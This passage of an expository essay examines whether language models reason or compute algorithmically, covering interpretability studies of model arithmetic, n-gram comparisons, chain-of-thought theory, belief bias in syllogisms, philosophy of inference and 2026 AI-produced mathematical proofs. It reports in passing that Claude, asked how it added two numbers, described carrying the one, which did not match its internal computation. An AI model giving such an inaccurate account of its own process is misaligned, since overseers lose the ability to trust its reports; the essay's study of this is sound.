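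Every network is algorithmic in a trivial sense, because it computes its scores with a finite list of multiplications and additions. That doesn't answer the critics, who want to know whether those operations amount to an algorithm for adding numbers or only one for producing probabilities. Answering that question requires examining the network's internal computations.

Nanda and colleagues did so in 2023 with a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The answer to such a sum is the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorized these and failed on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rose steeply to nearly 100%.

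By then the network was representing each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn brings the total back to zero, just as 113 does. Trigonometric identities let a network add angles without a table:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network multiplies and adds the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get the sines and cosines of their sum. It then gives the highest score to the answer whose angle fits best.

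This result refutes the claim that a system selected by statistics cannot compute by an algorithm. It doesn't show that language models do so, because this network learned only one small task. Even on that task, the training objective didn't determine the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) recount in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that other researchers found some networks of this type using a different procedure, which they named "Pizza" to go with Nanda's "Clock".

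### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock method in three models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

The models represented a number on several dials at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line that tracks its size. (A circle combined with a line makes a helix.) A number's position on the ten-dial gives its last digit, and its position on the two-dial says whether it is odd or even. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

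| Dial | 36 | 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The hundred-dial would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. On the ten-dial, 94 and 95 are 36° apart, so the network can determine the last digit from a much rougher reading.

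To check that the models use these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the right one. They rebuilt the right number from nine quantities (the line, plus a sine and a cosine for each dial). In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the number's complete vector. Removing the dials did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

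Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of the computation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores. The account is weakest for the middle stage, because they suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities there but they could not isolate the step.

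### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and covered all four basic operations.

A heuristic here is a simple rule that an individual neuron carries out. Neurons are the units that work on each position's vector between rounds of attention. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the remainder when a number is divided, such as a remainder of 0 when the first number is divided by 2.

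Several rules together can give the answer even when none of them does alone. Suppose one rule favors results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those from 130 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. If each rule adds 1 to the score of every result it favors, the softmax makes 158 about 20 times (e³) as likely as a number that satisfies none, and about 2.7 times as likely as one that satisfies two.

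About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Of the most important neurons, 91% fitted one of the types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had enough relevant rules, but they supported the right answer slightly less strongly. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually from the earliest stage of training that Nikankin and colleagues examined, and they found no sign that the model had used a different method before then.

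Anthropic's 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another works out the last digit. According to a review of the longer paper behind the post, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the second path uses something like a look-up table, in which a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to a number from 88 to 97, 95 is the only candidate ending in 5. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the trace.

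### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the conflict is about the level of description. A neuron that follows the two-dial of the sum also carries out the rule "the answer is even". One that follows the ten-dial picks out last digits, and one with a broad peak on the hundred-dial picks out a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe GPT-J's neurons as mixtures of periodic waves like these, and the fitted mixtures preserve about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues may therefore be describing many of the same neurons. Claude's two paths also fit this account, since a fast dial can supply the last digit of the sum and a slow one its size.

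Researchers still disagree about whether the network first forms the sum as one quantity and then reads the answer from it, or whether separate rules each directly raise the scores of certain answers. The intervention evidence for a single quantity is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one method among several. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features play a role, but think they are only part of the mechanism. It is too early to choose between the two accounts, and different models may well combine the two mechanisms differently.

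Both studies used numbers short enough to be single tokens, whereas the point of column addition is that it works on numbers of any length. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) covers sums of several longer numbers, which the model answers one digit at a time. The vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit, and within each cluster they separate according to the carry from the column to the right. This evidence is correlational, but the carry is the variable that the schoolbook algorithm needs. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also reports that transformers trained on arithmetic divide it into subtasks such as making a carry.

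In *The Shape of Addition*, the errors are concentrated in the gaps between clusters. Written digits are discrete, but a network represents a digit as a position in a continuous space, which can fall between a 4 and a 5. A network may therefore have the right variables and still get some inputs wrong.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When the Qwen models got digits wrong toward the right-hand end of the answer, those digits mostly still matched the correct ones in being odd or even. Wrong digits toward the left tended to be off by one, as if from a mistaken carry. If correct answers came "just by chance", we would not expect the wrong ones to follow this pattern.

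### Is the bag closer to analogy or to an algorithm?

The bag of heuristics resembles completion by similarity in that many partial matches each add some support and the best-supported answer wins. But the support comes from general patterns, rather than from remembered cases as in an exemplar model. "Numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5" is true of every such sum and doesn't depend on how often anyone has written down 36 + 59. Analogy in Gentner's sense also requires a base case whose relations the network carries over to a new one, and there is no base case here.

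The bag of heuristics is therefore closer to an algorithm, although its rules aren't guaranteed to single out the right answer every time. In Claude's case, the heuristics could fall only slightly short of that guarantee. If the estimate of the sum's size were always off by less than five, the estimate and the last digit together would determine every sum, and the two heuristics would make up an exact algorithm.

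*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) cites, as support for the parrot hypothesis, a finding that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training text. But a model has more opportunity to learn an accurate vector for a common number, and an accurate vector would help rotation as much as it would help recall. The finding would be persuasive support if the effect came from the frequency of whole sums.

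### How often n-grams give the same answer

The critics have better evidence from ordinary text, where most tokens are not answers to sums. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer on simple children's stories and compared its predictions with rules based on counts from the same stories. A rule could match each of the last seven tokens exactly, ignore it, or accept any token in its place. For a context ending in "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed "the [any word] dog" in the stories. On new stories, the best rule's top prediction matched the transformer's for up to 79% of tokens. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

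Those percentages are weaker evidence for the objection than they seem, because Nguyen chose the best of 378 rules separately for every token, according to which came closest to the transformer's own prediction. A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest matching context of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer on 57% of tokens. Deciding which of the preceding words matter is a large part of predicting, and the rules behind the 79% figure don't explain how the transformer does it. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, and thinks leading models clearly go well beyond them.

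Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 versions of language models saved during training, with up to 12 billion weights. They used three measures to predict the log-probability a model gave a word: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context. At a peak early in training, these measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share then fell, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below half.

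The match with n-gram predictions fell furthest in the largest models, when they were starting to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may have to pass through n-gram prediction before they learn more abstract patterns. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar trend with size, using 3,085 sentence openings that people had completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The correlation between a model's predictions and 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The larger models generally matched people's completions better.

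Agreement with n-grams is also weaker evidence than it seems, because n-gram counts record real facts about language. Someone who understands English expects "chips" after "fish and", which is also the table's prediction. And if one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, a model could use a flawless algorithm for all of them with hardly any effect on these averages.

### Multiplication and its growing number of steps

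The most influential evidence for the objection came from testing models on problems of increasing size. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but almost none of the four-digit by four-digit ones. After they trained GPT-3 on many smaller multiplications, it solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of computations from their training data instead of following a general procedure.

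Even a system that follows the procedure should become somewhat less accurate on larger problems. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine products of single digits, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. (Zeros make it easier, so *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits.) If GPT-4's only fault had been an occasional slip on a digit product, its 59% accuracy on the smaller problems would imply about 39% on the larger ones (0.59^(16/9)). It did far worse, so Dziri and colleagues were probably right that it lacked a reliable general method.

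More recent work shows that a transformer can represent such a method, so an inability to represent it isn't the reason. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed a transformer that had learned multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, a training method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. The model stored products of pairs of digits at earlier positions and used attention to retrieve them when computing later digits of the answer. It represented digits using waves, much as the models that add by rotation do.

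A model with standard training didn't develop these representations. When Bai and colleagues also trained such a model to predict the running sum, it learned to multiply. This finding supports part of the objection, because training only on the correct answer tokens had not produced the algorithm. But a modest change to the training did produce it, and the result was still a network fitted to examples.

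### A fixed amount of work per token

A transformer uses the same number of layers to predict every token, whether it is completing "the capital of France is" or multiplying two ten-digit numbers. The layers run in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, can go into a single prediction.

Suppose there are five cups on a table and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The obvious way to find where each cup ends up is to follow the instructions in order, but a long enough list has more instructions than the network has layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such circuits can't solve the cups problem, so no choice of weights would work for lists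 of every length.

A chain of thought lifts this limit. The model can write down the arrangement of the cups after each instruction and read it back, so each prediction involves only a small change. The text serves as memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of intermediate tokens can grow as a polynomial of the input's length (its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most algorithms people use in practice run in polynomial time, including those for sorting and for finding the shortest route on a map.

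The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The earlier limit doesn't explain the failures at multiplication, because fixed-depth circuits can multiply numbers of any length if they are wide enough. Bai and colleagues better explain these failures by showing that the difficulty lay in learning the method.

Intermediate steps can still help with problems that a single pass could in principle solve, because they make each prediction easier. A model that writes out a long multiplication digit by digit is carrying out an algorithm by predicting tokens, and its accuracy depends on how reliably it predicts each one.

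Writing out steps isn't enough if the steps are too large. In the mathematical survey *Large Language Models* (2026), a model tried to multiply 473 by 45 using the standard written method and got the wrong answer. It got the right answer when the prompt listed the basic skills, such as multiplying two single digits, and included a worked example that combined them to find a product. The model solved one of three further problems without this help and all three with it.

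## The objection that prediction is not logic, and whether models reason

A model that always multiplies correctly could still be very bad at working out what follows from a set of premises. Critics say prediction can't supply this logical ability either. A deduction is valid when its form guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, whatever the argument is about. For example, "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C" is valid whether the terms are whales, mammals and animals with lungs or invented words with no meaning.

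Analogy offers no such guarantee, because things that are alike in many ways can differ in the one that matters. Whales have the shape and habitat of sharks but no gills. Matching relations instead of surface features helps, but relations can mislead too. A planet could orbit the sun at any distance, so Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system suggests that electrons in an atom could have any energy, but they can have only certain energies.

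The difference in reliability between deduction and analogy grows with the length of the argument. Twenty valid steps from true premises always lead to a true conclusion. If each of twenty analogical steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

A critic can therefore accept the whole argument that prediction is analogy and use it to question whether models reason. If models handle new text by its likeness to old text, we should expect them to judge arguments partly by how familiar they look, and to make mistakes when a familiar-looking argument is invalid.

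### Believable conclusions

Syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises, let an experimenter vary the form and the subject separately:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are animals. | All birds can fly. All penguins are birds. So all penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All roses are plants. Some plants have thorns. So some roses have thorns. | All cats are animals. All dogs are animals. So all cats are dogs. |

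If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. To judge the argument about penguins correctly, the solver has to assume that all birds can fly.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave syllogisms to language models and people. The believability of the conclusion biased both groups' judgments of validity. Both groups were fairly reliable on an easier task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the subject matter had only a modest effect there.

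They also used the Wason selection task, which is more than 50 years old. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver has to pick the cards that could prove the rule false. These are A and 7, but many people pick A and 4. In a more realistic version, each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18. People find it much easier to see that they should turn over the cards for the beer and the 16-year-old, although the problem has the same form. Like people, the models did better when the problem was realistic.

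A solver that used only the form of an argument would show none of these effects. But a solver can show them and still be sensitive to form. Suppose a system decides whether an argument is valid by adding up two kinds of evidence:

log(P(valid) / P(invalid)) = 2f + b

Here f is 1 if the form is valid and −1 if it isn't, and b is 1 if the conclusion is believable and −1 if it isn't. The system then accepts the four arguments with these probabilities:

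| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.95 (dogs) | 0.73 (penguins) |
| Invalid | 0.27 (roses) | 0.05 (cats) |

This system is biased, since it accepts the argument about roses five times as often as the one about cats. But if it always gave its more probable answer, it would be right about all four arguments. If the two weights were swapped, it would be wrong about penguins and roses. So whether a biased system answers correctly depends on how large the effect of belief is compared with the effect of form.

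McCoy and colleagues' account of the shift cipher would predict a bias of this kind. People mostly write down arguments for things they believe, so the plausibility of a conclusion is a good clue that a text will present it as following from the premises. The models may also have learned the bias from the mistakes of the people who wrote their training data.

We don't conclude from belief bias that people can't reason, so it isn't enough to show that models can't. But the comparison with people is only weak evidence that models do reason, because similar errors can have different causes. A logic student can also learn to avoid this error by replacing "penguins" with a letter and checking the form. The findings date from 2022, so they are poor evidence of how well current models can do this when they write out their steps.

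### Chains of thought on unfamiliar ground

Writing out the steps ought to help a model, because it can break a long argument into small steps of a familiar kind. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that this helps only on problems statistically similar to the training data. They hypothesize that a model learns in training what chains of thought tend to look like and then writes approximations of them, so the method should fail as problems diverge from that data.

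This is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know exactly what it trained on. Zhao and colleagues instead trained models from scratch in an artificial environment, DataAlchemy, where they fully controlled the training data. They then changed the task, length or format of the problems. In an invented example, a model has only practiced making two changes in a row to a string of letters. A pair of changes it has never had to combine would be a new task, three changes in a row would be a new length, and the same request in a different layout would be a new format.

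Zhao and colleagues found that chains of thought became brittle when they tested the models outside the training distribution, so they call the reasoning a mirage. The failures with new formats are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the models had learned to reason, because what follows from a set of premises doesn't depend on their format.

This is good evidence that training on text can produce chains of thought that only imitate reasoning, but weaker evidence that it always does. Li and Webb's networks were also small and trained from scratch, and they learned either variables or token habits depending on how varied their training was. A model trained on a few artificial operations has seen little variety, while commercial models train on a large part of everything people have published. The controlled environment makes the experiment clean, but also makes the result hard to extend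 to commercial models.

Results on larger models are less stark. GPT-4 handled alphabets invented for the test about as well as people did, once it could write and run code. Using a chain of thought raised o1's accuracy on ciphers, but it still did better when the answer was an ordinary sentence. Unfamiliarity seems to lower these models' accuracy somewhat without making it collapse.

The claim that models fail outside their training distribution can be tested only if someone specifies in advance which problems lie outside it. Otherwise, a critic can always decide after a success that the problem was within the distribution, because almost any problem resembles something in trillions of tokens of training text.

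Open problems in mathematics are the obvious candidates, because no text contains their solutions. A defender of the mirage view could answer that each step of a new proof is of a familiar kind. This is probably true, but it is also true of most human proofs. If reasoning can consist of putting familiar steps in a new order to reach a new result, calling it a mirage is misleading.

### The Tortoise and the triangle

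Supporters of the analogy view can also question whether logic is as independent of likeness as the critics suppose. To apply "all A are B; all B are C; so all A are C" to a paragraph about whales, a reader must first recognize, without help from the rule, that the paragraph has that form.

The classic argument in this area is a comic dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, and they discuss a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

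- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept Z by logic. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as a third premise, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs a statement D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and after that he needs another, and so on forever.

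No one replied to the piece during Carroll's lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017), but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference isn't another premise. Writing the rule down only adds a sentence to reason from, and somebody still has to take the step. The philosopher Peter Winch drew a broader lesson, that no further set of rules can sum up how to apply rules properly. This is closer to what the analogy view needs. A rule about triangles doesn't determine which shapes are triangles, and if a second rule does, someone has to apply that rule too. At some point a reasoner must treat a case as covered by a rule without consulting another rule. On the analogy view, it does so because the case resembles earlier ones.

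### What is left for the rule to do

If every reasoner needs some ability that no list of rules can replace, then evidence that a language model relies on recognition doesn't show that it can't reason logically. This helps the analogy view against one version of the objection.

Not all recognition is analogy. A short program could look for two sentences of the form "All … are …", check that the end of one is the same string as the start of the other, and print the conclusion. The Tortoise's trick doesn't work on this program, because the program carries out the rule instead of listing it as a premise. It compares the words with each other, never with an earlier case. The heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 do something similar when they compare two tokens in a row and pass on "same as the first item".

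Ordinary language is harder for such a program. In an old joke, nothing is better than eternal happiness, and a cheese sandwich is better than nothing, so a cheese sandwich is better than eternal happiness. The sentences fit a valid pattern (if X is better than Y and Z is better than X, then Z is better than Y), but "nothing" doesn't name a thing. A solver has to understand the sentences to notice this. People may well understand them by drawing on similar sentences whose meaning they already know, and the analogy view is most plausible here.

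However, the rule still matters once a reasoner has recognized the form. The argument "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" is valid, but "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is not, because a burst pipe could also have wet the street. The two arguments use the same words and sound about equally sensible, so a system that could judge arguments only by their overall similarity to good ones would have trouble telling them apart.

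The rule also makes familiarity irrelevant, so a conclusion about an obscure animal is as secure as one about dogs if both arguments have the same valid form. That suggests a test like the one Hofmann and colleagues used for word endings. If a model has clearly identified the form and its confidence in the conclusion still depends on how often similar arguments occur in text, something besides the rule is influencing its answer. The experiments on syllogisms can't quite show this, because a model could give a biased answer either by misidentifying the form or by identifying it and then ignoring it.

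Hofstadter would not mind if models turned out to rely mostly on analogy, since he regards reasoning as peripheral to thought. But his view makes it more important to know what reasoning is before deciding whether a model does it.

### Reasoning as getting answers right

On the least demanding account, a system reasons if it correctly solves new problems that people would have to reason about. How it solves them doesn't matter, so an analogical mechanism or a collection of heuristics would qualify if it worked well enough.

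The account has the great advantage that anyone can test it, but it is too broad. A pocket calculator gives correct answers to sums that nobody has done before, and hardly anyone would say that it reasons. The look-up machine that Block imagined would also pass, because its designers could have stored the answer to any problem a tester might bring. Testers can best guard against look-up by using problems that nobody has solved.

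A right answer can come from a poor method. On one ConceptARC puzzle, Gemini got the right answer by using the numerical order of the digits that stood for colors. Someone who counts only right answers would credit Gemini with the same reasoning as a person who understood the puzzle.

### Reasoning as steps that cause the answer

A stricter account of reasoning requires the system to pass through intermediate steps that produce the answer. This excludes look-up, as well as any chain of thought that a model writes but doesn't use to get the answer.

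An experimenter can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing the step. Suppose a model working out 17 × 6 + 9 writes that 17 × 6 is 102 and then answers 111. The experimenter replaces 102 with 112 and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes 121, the written step helped produce it. If the answer is still 111, the step may have had no effect, though the model might also have corrected for the error.

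The steps don't have to be written down. Claude says it carries the one when it adds, which is wrong, but its network does produce the answer through other steps. So a false report about the steps doesn't prove that there weren't any.

Structure mapping satisfies this account easily. When an electrical circuit is compared with a subway, the prediction that a resistor will reduce the current depends on pairing the resistor with the barrier. Without that pairing, the prediction would not follow. Yang and colleagues' circuit in a language model passes the corresponding test, since removing any one of its three types of head stops the model from producing the answer. A vote among similar exemplars is a more doubtful case. The vote causes the answer, but it is a single step, a weighted average, and calling that reasoning stretches the word.

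Reasoning requires more than steps that help cause the answer. Suppose a model writes a line of poetry in the middle of a calculation, and one of the words happens to make the right digit more likely. The line helps cause the right answer but is not a reason for it. The account must also require that the steps support the conclusion, and perhaps that the reasoner recognizes that they do.

### Reasoning as taking the premises to support the conclusion

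Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, made that last requirement explicit in his account of inference, by which he means reasoning with beliefs (Boghossian 2014). His Taking Condition requires a thinker who infers something to take "his premises to support his conclusion" and to draw the conclusion because of that.

The condition distinguishes between inferring one belief from another and merely being led from one to the other. Suppose a man remembers that he has to give a speech tomorrow. If he concludes that he can't go out to dinner tomorrow, he has made an inference. If the thought of the speech makes him so anxious that he starts to believe he is ill, one belief has caused another, but he hasn't inferred anything.

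Carroll's regress arises here in a new form. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means *believing* that they do, this belief looks just like Achilles' statement C, and the thinker still has to get from A, B and C to Z. Saying that it means following a rule doesn't obviously help, because the thinker then has to work out what the rule requires in this case, which seems to be another inference.

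One possible reply is that the rule-following happens in subpersonal processes that nobody is aware of. Boghossian rejects this for the kind of reasoning he means, in which people know, or could come to know, why they move from some beliefs to others. Wright (2012), commenting on an earlier version of the argument, agrees that the reply fails if we accept the Taking Condition, and concludes that we should reject the condition.

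Other critics reject the condition for different reasons. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues against it without calling it incoherent. He says that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that philosophers don't need it to understand what inference is. Many also suspect that the condition is too demanding, since a small child who hears the front door and expects her mother probably has no view about whether the sound supports her expectation.

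Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, explains the Taking Condition's appeal differently. He thinks it is attractive only because it seems to explain why it would be very strange to say "It rained, so the street is wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." He compares this with the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it," and thinks a theory of inference has to explain the strangeness.

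In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) continues to defend what he calls an agential conception, in which inferring is something a thinker does rather than something that happens to them.

If Boghossian is right, relying on analogy wouldn't by itself keep language models from reasoning. A physicist who predicts a drop in current from the behavior of a crowd takes the comparison to support the prediction and makes the prediction for that reason, as the Taking Condition requires. The condition applies to bad inferences as well as good ones, so an inference by analogy can meet it even when its conclusion is wrong.

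Two other requirements for reasoning are harder to meet. A model would have to have beliefs, and many philosophers would dispute that it does, however good its proofs are. It would also have to draw its conclusions *because* it took the premises to support them. A model can write "this follows because", but Claude's remark about carrying the one shows that such a sentence may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

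A weaker version of the condition could be tested experimentally. Researchers could look for a signal inside a network that represents whether the premises support the conclusion, then alter the signal while leaving the premises unchanged. If the model stopped drawing the conclusion, the signal would play at least part of the role that Boghossian gives to taking. Yang and colleagues' patching experiments come fairly close, but they changed which pattern the model followed without testing whether it represents one pattern as better supported than the other. A positive result also wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that taking requires awareness.

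If Wright and Smithies are right, models are much better candidates for reasoning, because they would need only steps that support and cause the answer. Whether models reason therefore depends partly on a philosophical dispute about human inference that predates large language models.

### The proofs of 2026

If reasoning is judged only by right answers, the evidence changed completely in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for being unable to multiply consistently. He ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably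 the most famous open problem.

djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had produced over the past decade. A higher share for AI would have been a reason to play down its results, because a fast computer can refute a claim about all whole numbers by trying a great many until it finds one for which the claim fails. A proof that the claim holds has to cover infinitely many cases at once, which is what valid forms of argument are for.

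A release by OpenAI on October 6 had almost the same proportion of counterexamples. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the problems. The model completely solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

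Many of these results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by one of a fixed set of rules, however plausible or absurd the conclusion is. It therefore doesn't have the bias toward plausible conclusions that Lampinen and colleagues found in people and models.

OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform is especially relevant to critics who say that prediction is neither algorithmic nor logical. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners and mobile phones use it all the time. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the result of November 24, which applies to circuits whose gates each form a weighted sum of two earlier values. The smallest possible number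 of gates is about

N · √(log N)

apart from a factor smaller than any fixed power of log N. When N is a million, the factor that multiplies N falls from about 20 to about 4.5, which would make the calculation four or five times cheaper at best. The model of cost also ignores moving data around, which takes up much of the time in real devices, so the practical effect is small.

Half of the result is an algorithm that starts from a simpler relative of the Fourier transform and writes it as a product of many operations that multiply by plus or minus one. When the circuit processes many inputs together, a polynomial gives the exact result at almost every position, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of operations. The positions where the polynomial fails are known in advance, and the algorithm repairs them separately.

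The other half is a deduction about every circuit of this kind, which trying out circuits could not have established. It shows that any small enough circuit can be turned into a matrix made of two simple parts, one of low rank (a few rows determine all the others) and one with few nonzero entries. It then shows that a Fourier matrix doesn't allow this unless the circuit has about N√(log N) gates. Mathematicians had been trying since the 1970s to prove, without special restrictions, that even one explicit transform of this general type needs more than a fixed multiple of N gates.

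The Lean version covers both halves. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt it on a home computer, which took about four hours, and found no gaps or added axioms. Ikesan also tested a false version of the theorem, with an exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the checker rejected it.

Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to recognize that the statement is the theorem mathematicians cared about. Maier compared the formal statement with the theorem and found that they match.

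These proofs refute the claim that systems of this kind cannot produce valid new deductions. They also refute Bender's remark that a model's correct outputs are correct "just by chance", at least as a general description. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and a model could not produce that much correct mathematics by luck.

### Familiar tricks in distant problems

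Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how someone came up with it, so the critics' contrast between analogy and logic partly confuses finding an argument with justifying it. A system could come up with every step by analogy and still produce a valid deduction, provided that something removes the invalid steps.

Analogy may have played a part. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who responded to the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick of replacing a smooth geometric space (a manifold) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended the work in another paper. The trick and both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart". The proof about the zeta function is somewhat similar. According to Leech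 and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes) and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Applying a known technique to a quite different subject looks a lot like analogy in Gentner's sense. But a system might also reach the same result by trying every technique it knows on every problem, or by applying a general rule about when the technique works. The finished papers don't show which of these happened. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems, and a summary of a chain of thought is not a record of what the network computed.

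Generating and testing many attempts can make a weak source of ideas look strong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on each independent attempt, and a checker recognizes a correct proof without fail. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The validity of the result would then depend heavily on the checker. The reported effort limits this explanation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues think rules out the use of thousands of agents at once. That much thinking could still include many failed attempts.

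In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao gave other reasons for caution about what such announcements show, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce successes and not failures, they often leave out the costs, and it is unclear how much people helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. At one extreme, the model repeats a published proof that people had overlooked. At the other, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it.

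OpenAI's October release partly addresses this, since it says OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. These rates are hardly a sign of poor reasoning, since no person had solved any of the problems. But they do show that someone who reads only the successful proofs would overestimate how reliable the method is.

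### Which training deserves the credit

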